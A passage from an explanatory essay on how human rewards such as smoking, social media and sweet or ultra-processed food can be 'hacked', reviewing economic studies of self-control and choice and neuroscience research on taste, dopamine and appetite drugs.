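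Later evidence from Europe also points the other way. In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (2015), the economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer found that higher cigarette prices lowered the life satisfaction of likely smokers, while smoking bans raised it among smokers who wanted to quit. The result for bans fits the idea that restrictions help people who already want to stop, but the effect of taxes remains unsettled.

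The test can also miss people whom a tax helps. Some smokers don't know they have a self-control problem, so they would see the tax as only a loss. Such smokers seem to be common. In a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked, cited by Gruber and Mullainathan, 56 percent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to quit were slightly more likely to be smoking five years later than the ones who didn't expect to.

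All such studies depend on happiness scales. People's answers shift with their mood and with the previous question, though they correlate with other signs of wellbeing, such as how often a person smiles and what acquaintances report. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic problem in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). A survey with three possible answers shows only which band of happiness a person falls into. To compare the average happiness of two groups, a researcher has to assume how happiness is spread within each band, and a different assumption can reverse the ranking. Gruber and Mullainathan's result is less vulnerable to this problem than most if one reads it only as a change in how many people chose the lowest answer.

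### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared what people would choose with what they expected to make them happier. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

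People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83 percent of the time on average. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including time, friends and a shorter commute, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In Denver, for example, 12 percent of respondents expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1 percent expected to be happier with the money but would take the sleep. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of students who expected one to make them happier chose the other.

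The gap between what students chose and what they expected to make them happier was widest for decisions they had described as important in their own lives. When asked to choose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35 percent chose the practical career even though they expected following their interests to make them happier.

Some psychologists have read similar results as evidence that people choose mistakenly. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, raises the possibility that researchers have instead misread what people want, and Benjamin and colleagues' data mostly support this explanation. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to explain it. When the researchers asked students about any choices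 they had made against their own predicted happiness, only 7 percent called them a mistake, and 23 percent thought they would regret them.

The researchers also asked some respondents which option they would *want themselves* to choose. This question applies Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it, and it comes closer to identifying reward hacking. In 28 percent of cases, the answer differed from the choice the respondent expected to make. Some of these cases may involve poor self-control, but respondents may also name the option that sounds more admirable.

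The study is also limited by its hypothetical choices, in which nobody gave up any sleep or money. Asking the same person both questions may also encourage different answers. When a separate group answered each question, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank by about a third.

### Forecasts and what followed

People's predictions of their own happiness may be wrong. Research on *affective forecasting* compares how people expect to feel with how they later report feeling. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for several years. Among former assistant professors, those who had won tenure reported being about as happy as those who had been denied it.

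Gilbert and the psychologist Timothy Wilson use the term *impact bias* for people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. If this bias is general, it could lead people to pursue a reward that disappoints them, even without any weakness of will. For example, an academic could give up years of evenings for a post that adds little to their happiness.

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues challenged the evidence that people exaggerate how strongly they will feel about events. Researchers commonly ask people how they will feel if an event happens, so they predict their feelings *about that event*. Later the researchers ask the same people how they feel *in general*, and work, the weather or a sore back also affects the answer. The forecast looks exaggerated because the two questions differ. When Levine and colleagues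 made both questions clearly about the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings much more accurately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. Even if Levine and colleagues are right about the questions, the older results still matter somewhat. Someone deciding whether to pursue tenure needs to know how happy they will be in general. They can't work that out from a correct forecast of how they will feel when they think about tenure, because they may not think about it often.

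Forecasting studies also assume that the chooser was aiming for happiness. A professor who wanted tenure so that she could finish a long project may have chosen well even if tenure made her no happier.

### Paying people to stay away

Economists can test a suspected false reward by taking it away and recording what happens. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those willing to accept $102 to deactivate, and used the rest as a comparison group.

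People who deactivated gained about an hour a day and spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their overall wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th if wellbeing follows a bell curve.

People asked for $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, but felt slightly better without it. Afterward they used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again. This suggests that some of them had overvalued Facebook and learned this by stopping, which is difficult to explain with revealed preference.

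Most of them still wanted a good deal of money to stay off, and they may have had reasons that a wellbeing survey misses, such as news, event invitations and contact with distant relatives. Each participant also left while their friends stayed, which may feel very different from everyone leaving together. Researchers have since examined this possibility by asking students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram. Participants also knew they had deactivated Facebook, so those who had read that social media is bad for them may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

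A much larger experiment found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report on about 35,000 people in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Those who left Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041. These averages may combine a large benefit for some users with none for others. Six weeks is also too short to show how people would use the time they saved over a year.

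### Demand for commitment

People who know they have a self-control problem may try to restrict their future choices. Someone who sticks to their plans has no use for such a restriction, so economists treat demand for one as evidence of a gap between what people do and what they want themselves to do.

Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used this idea in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They let some participants set daily time limits on their own use of social media and other apps. Setting a limit was optional and earned no reward, yet this group cut its use of the apps by about 16 percent, or 22 minutes a day. They paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks, and that group kept using them less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use builds a habit, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

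Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted a model with habit and self-control problems to these results. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This is higher than the 16 percent partly because it includes the effect of habits built up by earlier overuse. Unlike the 22 minutes, the 31 percent depends on the model, because it is the difference in use between real users and hypothetical ones who have the same tastes but no self-control problems.

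Wanting a restriction doesn't show that it helps. The best-known evidence that restrictions do help comes from Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In its second study, participants had three weeks to proofread three texts, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing a dollar for each day they were late. Participants given evenly spaced deadlines did best, those who set their own came next, and those with only a final deadline did worst.

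*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated that study with 124 participants, using methods registered in advance. The main result did not replicate, as deadlines made no significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Even so, about nine in ten of the people who could set themselves binding deadlines did so. Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the materials because the original authors could not supply them, and many of their participants never finished, whereas the original paper implies that everyone did. Those differences might explain why the result did not replicate, but the original finding is evidently not robust.

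Demand for commitment can also come partly from confusion. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), the economist Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. They are unlikely to have had both problems. Some probably misjudged the offer or felt they ought to say yes to the researchers. The limits in *Digital Addiction* are stronger evidence because people kept using them and their behaviour changed in the direction they had chosen.

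### Putting a price on the mistake

Economists call the part of a cost to oneself that a person fails to weigh when choosing an *internality*. The name is modelled on "externality", a cost that falls on other people. To measure it in money, they compare a person with an imaginary version of the same person who is fully informed and has no self-control problem. If the real person buys a certain amount at price *p*, and the informed, self-controlled version would buy that amount only at price *p\**, the internality per unit is

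*γ* = *p* − *p\**.

Suppose a man buys 20 − 2*p* packets of biscuits a month when a packet costs *p* pounds, but would buy 16 − 2*p* if he were informed and self-controlled. At £3 a packet he buys 14. If he were informed and self-controlled, he would buy 10 at that price, and would buy 14 only if the price were £1. The £2 difference is the internality per packet.

A tax of £2 raises the price to £5, and at that price the real man also buys 10 packets. This is why economists who want to correct an internality often propose a tax equal to it, including on sugary drinks. The four packets he no longer buys were worth between £1 and £3 each to his better self, or £2 on average. He paid £3 for each, so he was losing £4 a month on them. But he now pays £20 a month in tax on the other ten, so although the tax corrects his mistake, it leaves him £16 a month worse off unless the government returns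 the money or spends it on something he values.

*p\** is hard to find because nobody can observe the imaginary shopper. One method is to study real people who come close. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that American shoppers chose a national brand of headache remedy over a chemically identical store brand 26 percent of the time, while pharmacists did so only 9 percent of the time. If pharmacists otherwise have the same tastes as everyone else, the difference measures how much ignorance affects what people buy. That assumption is reasonable for aspirin but more doubtful for food, since people who know a lot about nutrition may have studied it because they already liked vegetables.

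Only the harm that a chooser neglects counts towards *γ*, so a figure for total harm can overstate the internality. Gruber and Mullainathan report that a pack of cigarettes does its smoker more than $35 of damage through earlier death alone, but this is the whole harm, and a rational addict would have taken all of it into account. As a rough guide, a smoker who gives future harm 90 percent of its proper weight neglects about $3.50 a pack. That is still several times the average American cigarette tax of the period, which was about 32 cents.

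### Whether there is a true preference to find

The formula assumes that the informed, self-controlled version of a person would want something definite, which the economist Robert Sugden says we can't generally assume. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden, argues that many behavioural economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, though psychology has found no such agent. On that picture, an economist can find a person's true preferences by correcting for the errors the shell causes.

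A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Most people would say that position shouldn't matter, but that doesn't mean the customer has a true preference that the display interfered with. Even with unlimited powers of reasoning, he might still feel more drawn to whichever he saw first. That would not be an error in logic, so removing his mistakes might leave him with no settled preference.

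This threatens the idea of a hacked reward as well as the formula, since both depend on what a person would want on reflection. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should drop that standard, ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, and leave people to judge the quality of their own choices.

Some economists reply that they don't need an inner agent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, in any circumstances the economist accepts as a fair test. The cafeteria customer sometimes chooses cake and sometimes fruit when both are available, so neither counts as better for him. The method avoids inventing preferences, but it often leaves options unranked. To rank more of them, the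 economist has to exclude some circumstances, such as drunkenness, which requires judging which choices were mistakes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a different reply in *On the Econ Within* (2016). He argues that we can say a man who misread a label would have chosen otherwise without supposing that there is a rational agent inside him. This seems right, and it covers errors of fact well, but self-control is harder. A man who resolves at breakfast not to smoke and then smokes at ten has the same information both times, so an economist who sides with his earlier resolution has added a value judgement to the data.

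In "Better Off, as Judged by Themselves" (2018), a reply to Sugden, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would let people judge for themselves whether a choice serves them. Many smokers and overeaters say they have a self-control problem and welcome help with it. Sugden answers that people also say such things because they think they should, and that someone who breaks a resolution may not regret it much.

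Sugden's objection is strongest where people have thought little about a choice and care little about the result. Someone who would take either cake or fruit isn't reward hacking by taking the cake, because he wouldn't object to that choice on reflection. But suppose a smoker has tried to quit four times, at some expense, and has said before, during and after each attempt that she wants to stop. She may not have a complete set of consistent preferences, but her clear preference about smoking is enough for it to count as a hack.

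## Sugar: how a taste stands in for nourishment

Newborn babies relax their faces and suck eagerly when given sugar water. Because this liking is inborn and easy to test in animals, researchers have traced it further than most human rewards, from the taste buds to what people buy. Sweetness stands in for nourishment, which means getting enough energy and the protein, fibre, vitamins and minerals that keep a person well.

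### Signals from the tongue and the gut

Taste is a quick prediction of what food will provide, since a person tastes sugar long before digesting it. Sweet receptors on the tongue respond to sugars, but also to other molecules that fit them, such as saccharin, which supplies no energy.

The gut also responds to sugar, though more slowly than the tongue. When sugar reaches the small intestine, sensors in its wall signal the brain, partly through the vagus nerve, which runs between the abdomen and the brainstem. In *The Gut–Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (2020), the neuroscientists Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a bottle of sugar water and another of water with a calorie-free sweetener. At first the mice drank about equally from both, but within two days they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Even mice without working sweet receptors learned to prefer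 it.

The brain links this later signal to the look and flavour of what the animal has just eaten, a process called *flavour-nutrient learning*. This seems to happen in people too. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, describes a 2017 experiment with sweetened drinks. The stronger a person's metabolic response to a drink, the more they came to like its flavour and the more strongly that flavour activated their striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain involved in motivation and habit.

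The gut signal is more reliable than taste, but it is still a proxy. It mostly responds to energy and does not quickly register that a meal lacks fibre or iron. Someone can live on food that satisfies both taste and the gut signal and become anaemic months later.

### How a food acquires its pull

The usual account of how the brain learns from these signals relies on the *prediction error*, which is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected:

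*δ* = *r* − *V*.

Here *r* is the reward received and *V* is the reward expected. After each experience, the expectation moves part of the way towards what happened:

new *V* = *V* + *αδ*,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose someone tries a new chocolate bar from the vending machine at work. The bar brings 10 units of reward every time, the person expects no reward at first, and *α* is 0.5.

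| Trial | Expected reward | Reward received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The third bar is as rewarding as the first, but the prediction error is a quarter as large. If the machine is empty on the fourth day, the reward is 0 and the predicted reward is 8.75, so the error is −8.75.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the response of monkeys' dopamine neurons to juice depended on whether the monkey expected it. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was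 due.

To explain why the burst moves to the light, the full formula adds the value of what the person now expects to happen next:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*′ − *V*,

where *V*′ is that new expectation and *γ* is a discount for delay. Someone who turns a corner and unexpectedly sees the vending machine has received nothing yet, so *r* is 0, and a moment earlier they were expecting nothing, so *V* is 0 too. But *V*′ is now 8.75. With almost no delay, the prediction error is also about 8.75, and the mere sight of the machine produces a burst. This is how a food comes to attract people before they taste it.

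The formula has no term for nourishment. With more trials, *V* approaches *r*, so the *V* of a sandwich that brings 6 units of reward settles at 6 and stays below the chocolate bar's.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed this theory in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022), arguing that dopamine in mice is better explained as a signal that helps them work out what caused a reward after they receive it. Under either theory, an animal learns which events go with a reward, whether or not the reward is good for the animal.

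### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have shown that the pull towards a thing, which they call *wanting*, and the pleasure of having it, which they call *liking*, depend on partly different brain systems. A person may therefore be drawn to chocolate for reasons other than expecting to enjoy it.

Berridge and Robinson measured how much rats liked a taste by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and human babies react in similar ways. In some rats, the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons that supply the striatum. These rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without a feeding tube, yet they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

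Raising dopamine increased wanting but, again, had little effect on liking. Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. The mice ran more directly towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract on the way, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it. To increase liking, researchers have to stimulate a few much smaller brain areas, for example with opioid drugs.

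The evidence in people is less direct. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine but rate sweet tastes as about as pleasant as other people do. Some of them develop compulsive gambling or eating when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. Both findings fit Berridge and Robinson's account, though rats' facial expressions and patients' ratings are different measures of pleasure.

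A reward that doesn't feel especially good can still make people repeat a behaviour. Someone may keep going back to a packet of biscuits they no longer enjoy much. Asking people how much they like a food can therefore miss part of what draws them to it.

### Sweetness without energy

Artificial sweeteners provide sweetness with little or none of the energy it usually predicts. Many people choose diet drinks for this reason, but if sweetness stops predicting energy, the body might respond less well to real sugar, or the person might eat more later in the day to make up the missing energy.

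The best evidence on compensation comes from trials in which people don't know whether their drink contains sugar. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily 250 ml can of either a sugary drink or a sugar-free one with sweeteners that tasted the same. After 18 months, the sugar-free group had gained 6.35 kg on average and the sugar group 7.37 kg. Both groups were bound to gain weight because the children were growing, but the sugar-free group evidently didn't eat enough extra food to make up for the missing calories.

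Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, mention the idea that separating sweetness from energy disrupts metabolism. This is still possible, and data on body weight alone can't rule it out. But sweeteners seem to do what most buyers want when they replace sugary drinks.

### Fat combined with carbohydrate

Few natural foods besides breast milk are rich in both fat and carbohydrate. Meat, nuts, fruit and grains mostly supply one or the other, while doughnuts, crisps and milk chocolate supply both. Animal experiments suggest that fat and sugar signal the brain by separate routes and that the two signals together have more effect than either alone.

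In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018), the neuroscientist Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues tested this in people. Participants bid for snacks while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with mostly one of them, even though the snacks contained the same energy and participants liked them equally. The striatum also responded more strongly to the combined snacks. Participants judged the energy density of fatty snacks better than that of carbohydrate or combined snacks, so a person may underestimate how much energy a doughnut contains while being especially drawn to it.

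Perszyk and colleagues repeated the auction with 60 Americans. Each participant saw pictures of 36 snacks in 120-calorie portions and bid up to $5 for each one. The computer picked one snack and made a random bid. Participants who outbid it paid for the snack and could eat it, and the others kept the $5. Bids come closer to measuring wanting than liking ratings do, because a high bid could cost the participant money.

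The result held up only in part. The 30 people of healthy weight bid more for combined snacks than for carbohydrate snacks, but their bids for combined and fatty snacks didn't differ reliably. The 30 people who were overweight or obese showed no preference for any kind. Perszyk and colleagues suggest that a poor diet may blunt gut signals. If so, combining fat and carbohydrate might help explain why people start overeating, but it would explain less well why they continue.

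Eating these foods regularly may also change what people want. In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (2023), Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues had people of normal weight eat a small snack every day for eight weeks on top of their usual diet. Those whose snack was high in fat and sugar came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake, though they gained no more weight than people who ate a plainer snack. The experiment changed fat and sugar together, so it can't show the effect of sugar alone.

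### Trials of ultra-processed diets

*Ultra-processed foods* are industrial products made largely from extracted starches, oils and proteins, usually with added flavourings, colourings or emulsifiers. The term comes from the Nova system, which classifies foods by how manufacturers process them and why. These foods supply about 55 percent of the calories Americans eat. They tend to contain more sugar and fat than other foods, so researchers can't easily tell from surveys whether the processing itself does any harm.

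In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each participant spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers designed the meals on the two diets to match in energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. They served twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

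People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. But they rated the two diets about equally pleasant and ate almost the same amount of sugar on both, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one. The extra energy came from fat and from carbohydrates other than sugar, so a stronger sweet signal explains this result poorly.

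Hall and colleagues discuss three other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute. The solid food in the ultra-processed diet also had about 85 percent more energy per gram, because the researchers had put much of the fibre into drinks to make the diets match. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, so people may have eaten more of everything to get enough. Hall and colleagues estimate that this could explain at most half the difference in intake.

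*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later reanalysis of the same data, found that people on the unprocessed diet ate meals that were 57 percent heavier than the ultra-processed meals but contained fewer calories, about 719 compared with 830. They filled up on fruit and vegetables and tended to choose foods dominated by either fat or carbohydrate.

Fullness is a second signal, and people normally use it to judge when they have eaten enough. It depends partly on how much food is in the stomach and how long a person has been eating. Soft, dense food can deliver a lot of energy before people feel full, so it weakens one of the main natural limits on pursuing a reward.

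### The trials that followed

A trial in the Netherlands tested eating speed directly. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each, both almost entirely ultra-processed. One diet was made up of foods with textures that slow eating, and the other of foods that people eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, although they liked both diets equally. The slow diet also got less of its energy from fat and more from protein, but Forde and colleagues found that this didn't explain the difference. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, also found that people who ate less because of texture didn't make up for it later.

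If texture can change intake this much within ultra-processed diets, processing itself can't be the whole explanation. Hall has since run a four-diet trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of foods that combine, for example, fat with sugar or salt, as he told the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024) reported his interim results, in which people ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet high in both energy density and these foods than on a minimally processed diet low in both.

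The longest of the controlled feeding trials produced a more modest result. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, delivered food to the homes of 55 English adults who were overweight or obese. Each was to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both following official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 1.05 percent of their body weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06 percent on the minimally processed one. Their usual diet was about two-thirds ultra-processed, so even the trial's ultra-processed diet was probably healthier than that.

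Dicken and colleagues also asked about cravings, which few of the other trials did. People said they had more control over their cravings and found it easier to resist a favourite food after the minimally processed diet than after the ultra-processed one. This measure fits the definition of reward hacking more closely than weight does, because it concerns a conflict between what people eat and what they want themselves to eat. However, people rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, and their LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet.

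*A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) argues that such trials don't show that processing causes obesity. It points out that ten people dropped out of Dicken and colleagues' trial while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, so those who stayed may have been unusually suited to the minimally processed diet. The difference in weight loss also appeared mainly on the first diet each person tried. These problems are serious because the difference was only one percentage point.

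Rutigliani and colleagues' objection to Hall's trial is weaker. They calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed in another two weeks, because people's intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. But intake also fell slightly on the unprocessed diet, so the gap narrowed more slowly than that. It averaged 508 calories over both weeks and 459 in the second, which implies about 557 in the first. At that rate it would have taken more than four further weeks to close, and nobody knows whether the decline would have continued at the same rate.

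A trial that Dolan describes comes closest to isolating the effect of processing. DiFeliceantonio, Zach Hutelin and colleagues gave healthy-weight adults one ultra-processed meal and one that wasn't, matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal produced a substantially larger rise in insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate, but people liked both foods equally and bid about the same for them. Processing seems to change how the body handles a meal, but it didn't make people want the food more when the nutrients were matched. We can't tell from single meals whether the extra insulin does any harm.

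### The milkshake and the missing surge

The largest direct test in people so far gives little support to the claim, common in popular accounts, that junk food floods the brain with dopamine as drugs do. Letrouit (2023) makes a similar claim in *The economics of innate rewards*, writing that the concentrated sugar in energy bars produces "a huge peak of dopamine".

Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, scanned 50 young adults before and after they drank a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so less tracer binds when the brain releases more dopamine. Stimulant drugs reduce binding in the striatum by about 10 to 20 percent. The milkshake produced no significant change in binding on average, and a person's response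 was not reliably related to their weight.

The method misses small releases of dopamine. Nicotine is addictive, yet it reduces binding by only about 5 percent, and some studies did not detect even that. The second scan also began half an hour after the first sip, so it measured the response after drinking, not the response to the taste. An earlier study of ten people, using a different procedure, found a quick response to the taste of a milkshake and a later one from the gut. A small pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, also detected a release. Darcey and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier positive results were chance findings in small samples.

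Individual differences may matter more than the average. People whose dopamine rose after the milkshake gave it an average pleasantness rating of 73, compared with 48 among the others. People with larger responses in part of the striatum also tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies at a buffet later in the study. These were exploratory findings among many comparisons, and the link with cookies was weak. The study also excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating, so it provides little evidence about the people most likely to have trouble with such food.

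The learning account could still be right even if the dopamine release were small. In the vending machine example, someone can learn to seek out the bar from prediction errors of any size, as long as the bar is more rewarding than the alternatives. But the study is evidence against the claim that a milkshake affects the brain as strongly as cocaine does.

### Sweet tooth and sugar addiction

Many health organisations advise people to eat fewer sweet things of any kind, partly on the theory that eating sweet food makes people like sweetness more. In *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study, randomized controlled trial*, Čad, Tang and colleagues (2023) noted that this theory had little evidence and designed a trial to test it. They supplied Dutch adults with part of their food for six months, giving one group few sweet products, another a normal amount and the third a large amount.

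Eva Čad and colleagues reported in 2025 that the three groups had not come to differ in how much they liked sweet tastes. The review *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* adds that the groups ate the same amount at a test breakfast and chose the same share of sweet foods. After one month, the group with few sweet products reported eating about 300 fewer calories a day than the normal group, but the difference soon disappeared.

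National data support the same conclusion. According to *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom*, British diets became less sweet between 2008 and 2019 while people got heavier. That comparison can't separate the effect of sweetness from everything else that changed, but the trial can, and it makes it unlikely that eating sweet food strengthens the taste for it in adults. The trial doesn't rule this out in small children. It also doesn't contradict Thanarajah and colleagues' result, since their snack was rich in fat as well as sugar.

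The dispute over "sugar addiction" grew largely out of experiments on rats. In *Evidence for Sugar Addiction* (2008), Nicole Avena, Pedro Rada and Bartley Hoebel gave rats sugar water for 12 hours a day and nothing to eat for the other 12. The rats began to binge. When the researchers gave them a drug that blocks opioids, their teeth chattered and their paws shook, as in withdrawal from morphine. Margaret Westwater, Paul Fletcher and Hisham Ziauddeen replied in *Sugar Addiction: The State of the Science* (2016) that rats behave this way only when their access to sugar is restricted, and found little evidence of sugar addiction in people.

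The case for food addiction in people is stronger for foods that combine ingredients than for sugar alone. Among people who can't stop eating, few binge on plain sugar, and *The battle over "food addiction"* notes that the high-fat foods people prefer, such as pizza and cookies, are almost always high in carbohydrate too. Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 percent of adults in the general population meet questionnaire criteria for food addiction, which include cravings, distress and failed attempts to cut down. Critics answer that such a questionnaire can pick up binge eating or strict dieting without showing that any food is an addictive substance.

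Someone can hack a reward without being addicted to it. A woman who still eats biscuits instead of dinner after trying five times to stop meets the definition of reward hacking, even if her brain doesn't respond to biscuits as it would to morphine. Whether biscuits are addictive matters more for treatment and for deciding how responsible manufacturers are.

### Snacks for next week and snacks for now

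Laboratory trials control what people are offered, so they reveal little about whether people regret what they choose. Economists have studied this by asking people to choose food twice, once in advance and once on the spot.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked about 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. The options included healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as chocolate bars. Some people would get their snack just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let people choose again.

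Some people chose a snack just after lunch, to be eaten just after lunch on another day. In advance, 26 percent picked an unhealthy snack, but on the day about 70 percent took one. Hunger can't easily explain the change, because they had just eaten both times. They had received no new information about chocolate in between, but the snack was now available immediately.

Among people choosing a snack to eat after lunch the following week, 42 percent of those who were hungry when asked picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 percent of those who weren't. They seem to have expected to be about as hungry then as they were when they chose. A choice made in advance is therefore an imperfect guide to what a person wants on reflection, because it depends partly on when they are asked.

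Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found similar reversals with real groceries. For *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), they ran home delivery programmes in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers chose their food in advance and could swap items on delivery. Many did, and they tended to swap healthier food for less healthy food. When the researchers later let customers commit to their advance orders, about half accepted, but those who had made swaps were less likely to commit than those who hadn't. The people with the most to gain from committing apparently didn't expect to change their minds, so the offer did little to help them.

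*Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), by Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky, estimates that the average American household would buy 31 to 37 percent less in sugary drinks if its members knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had no self-control problems. The estimate is based on households' shopping records and a survey that tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Households that knew more and reported better self-control bought less, even after the researchers adjusted for income, health and how much people said they liked the drinks.

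Partly on this basis, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky put the best national tax at between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. Like the comparison between pharmacists and other shoppers, their estimate assumes that people who know more about nutrition otherwise have the same tastes as people who know less. It also relies on people's reports of their own self-control, which Sugden distrusts. Teaching people about nutrition helps only if they use what they learn, but some avoid calorie counts or tell themselves that a daily can is a treat.

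### Changing the signal with a drug

Drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, offer a different kind of test because they alter the body's signals directly. After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which slows the emptying of the stomach and acts on parts of the brain that control appetite. The body breaks down the natural hormone within minutes, but the drugs imitate it for days, so in effect they produce part of the signal of having eaten without a meal.

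In a large trial led by John Wilding (2021), adults who were overweight or obese lost 14.9 percent of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide, compared with 2.4 percent on a placebo. People lose weight on the drug partly because they want less food. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity 12 weeks of semaglutide and 12 weeks of a placebo, and let them eat freely at meals after each period. On semaglutide they ate 24 percent fewer calories, reported fewer cravings and showed less preference for fatty food.

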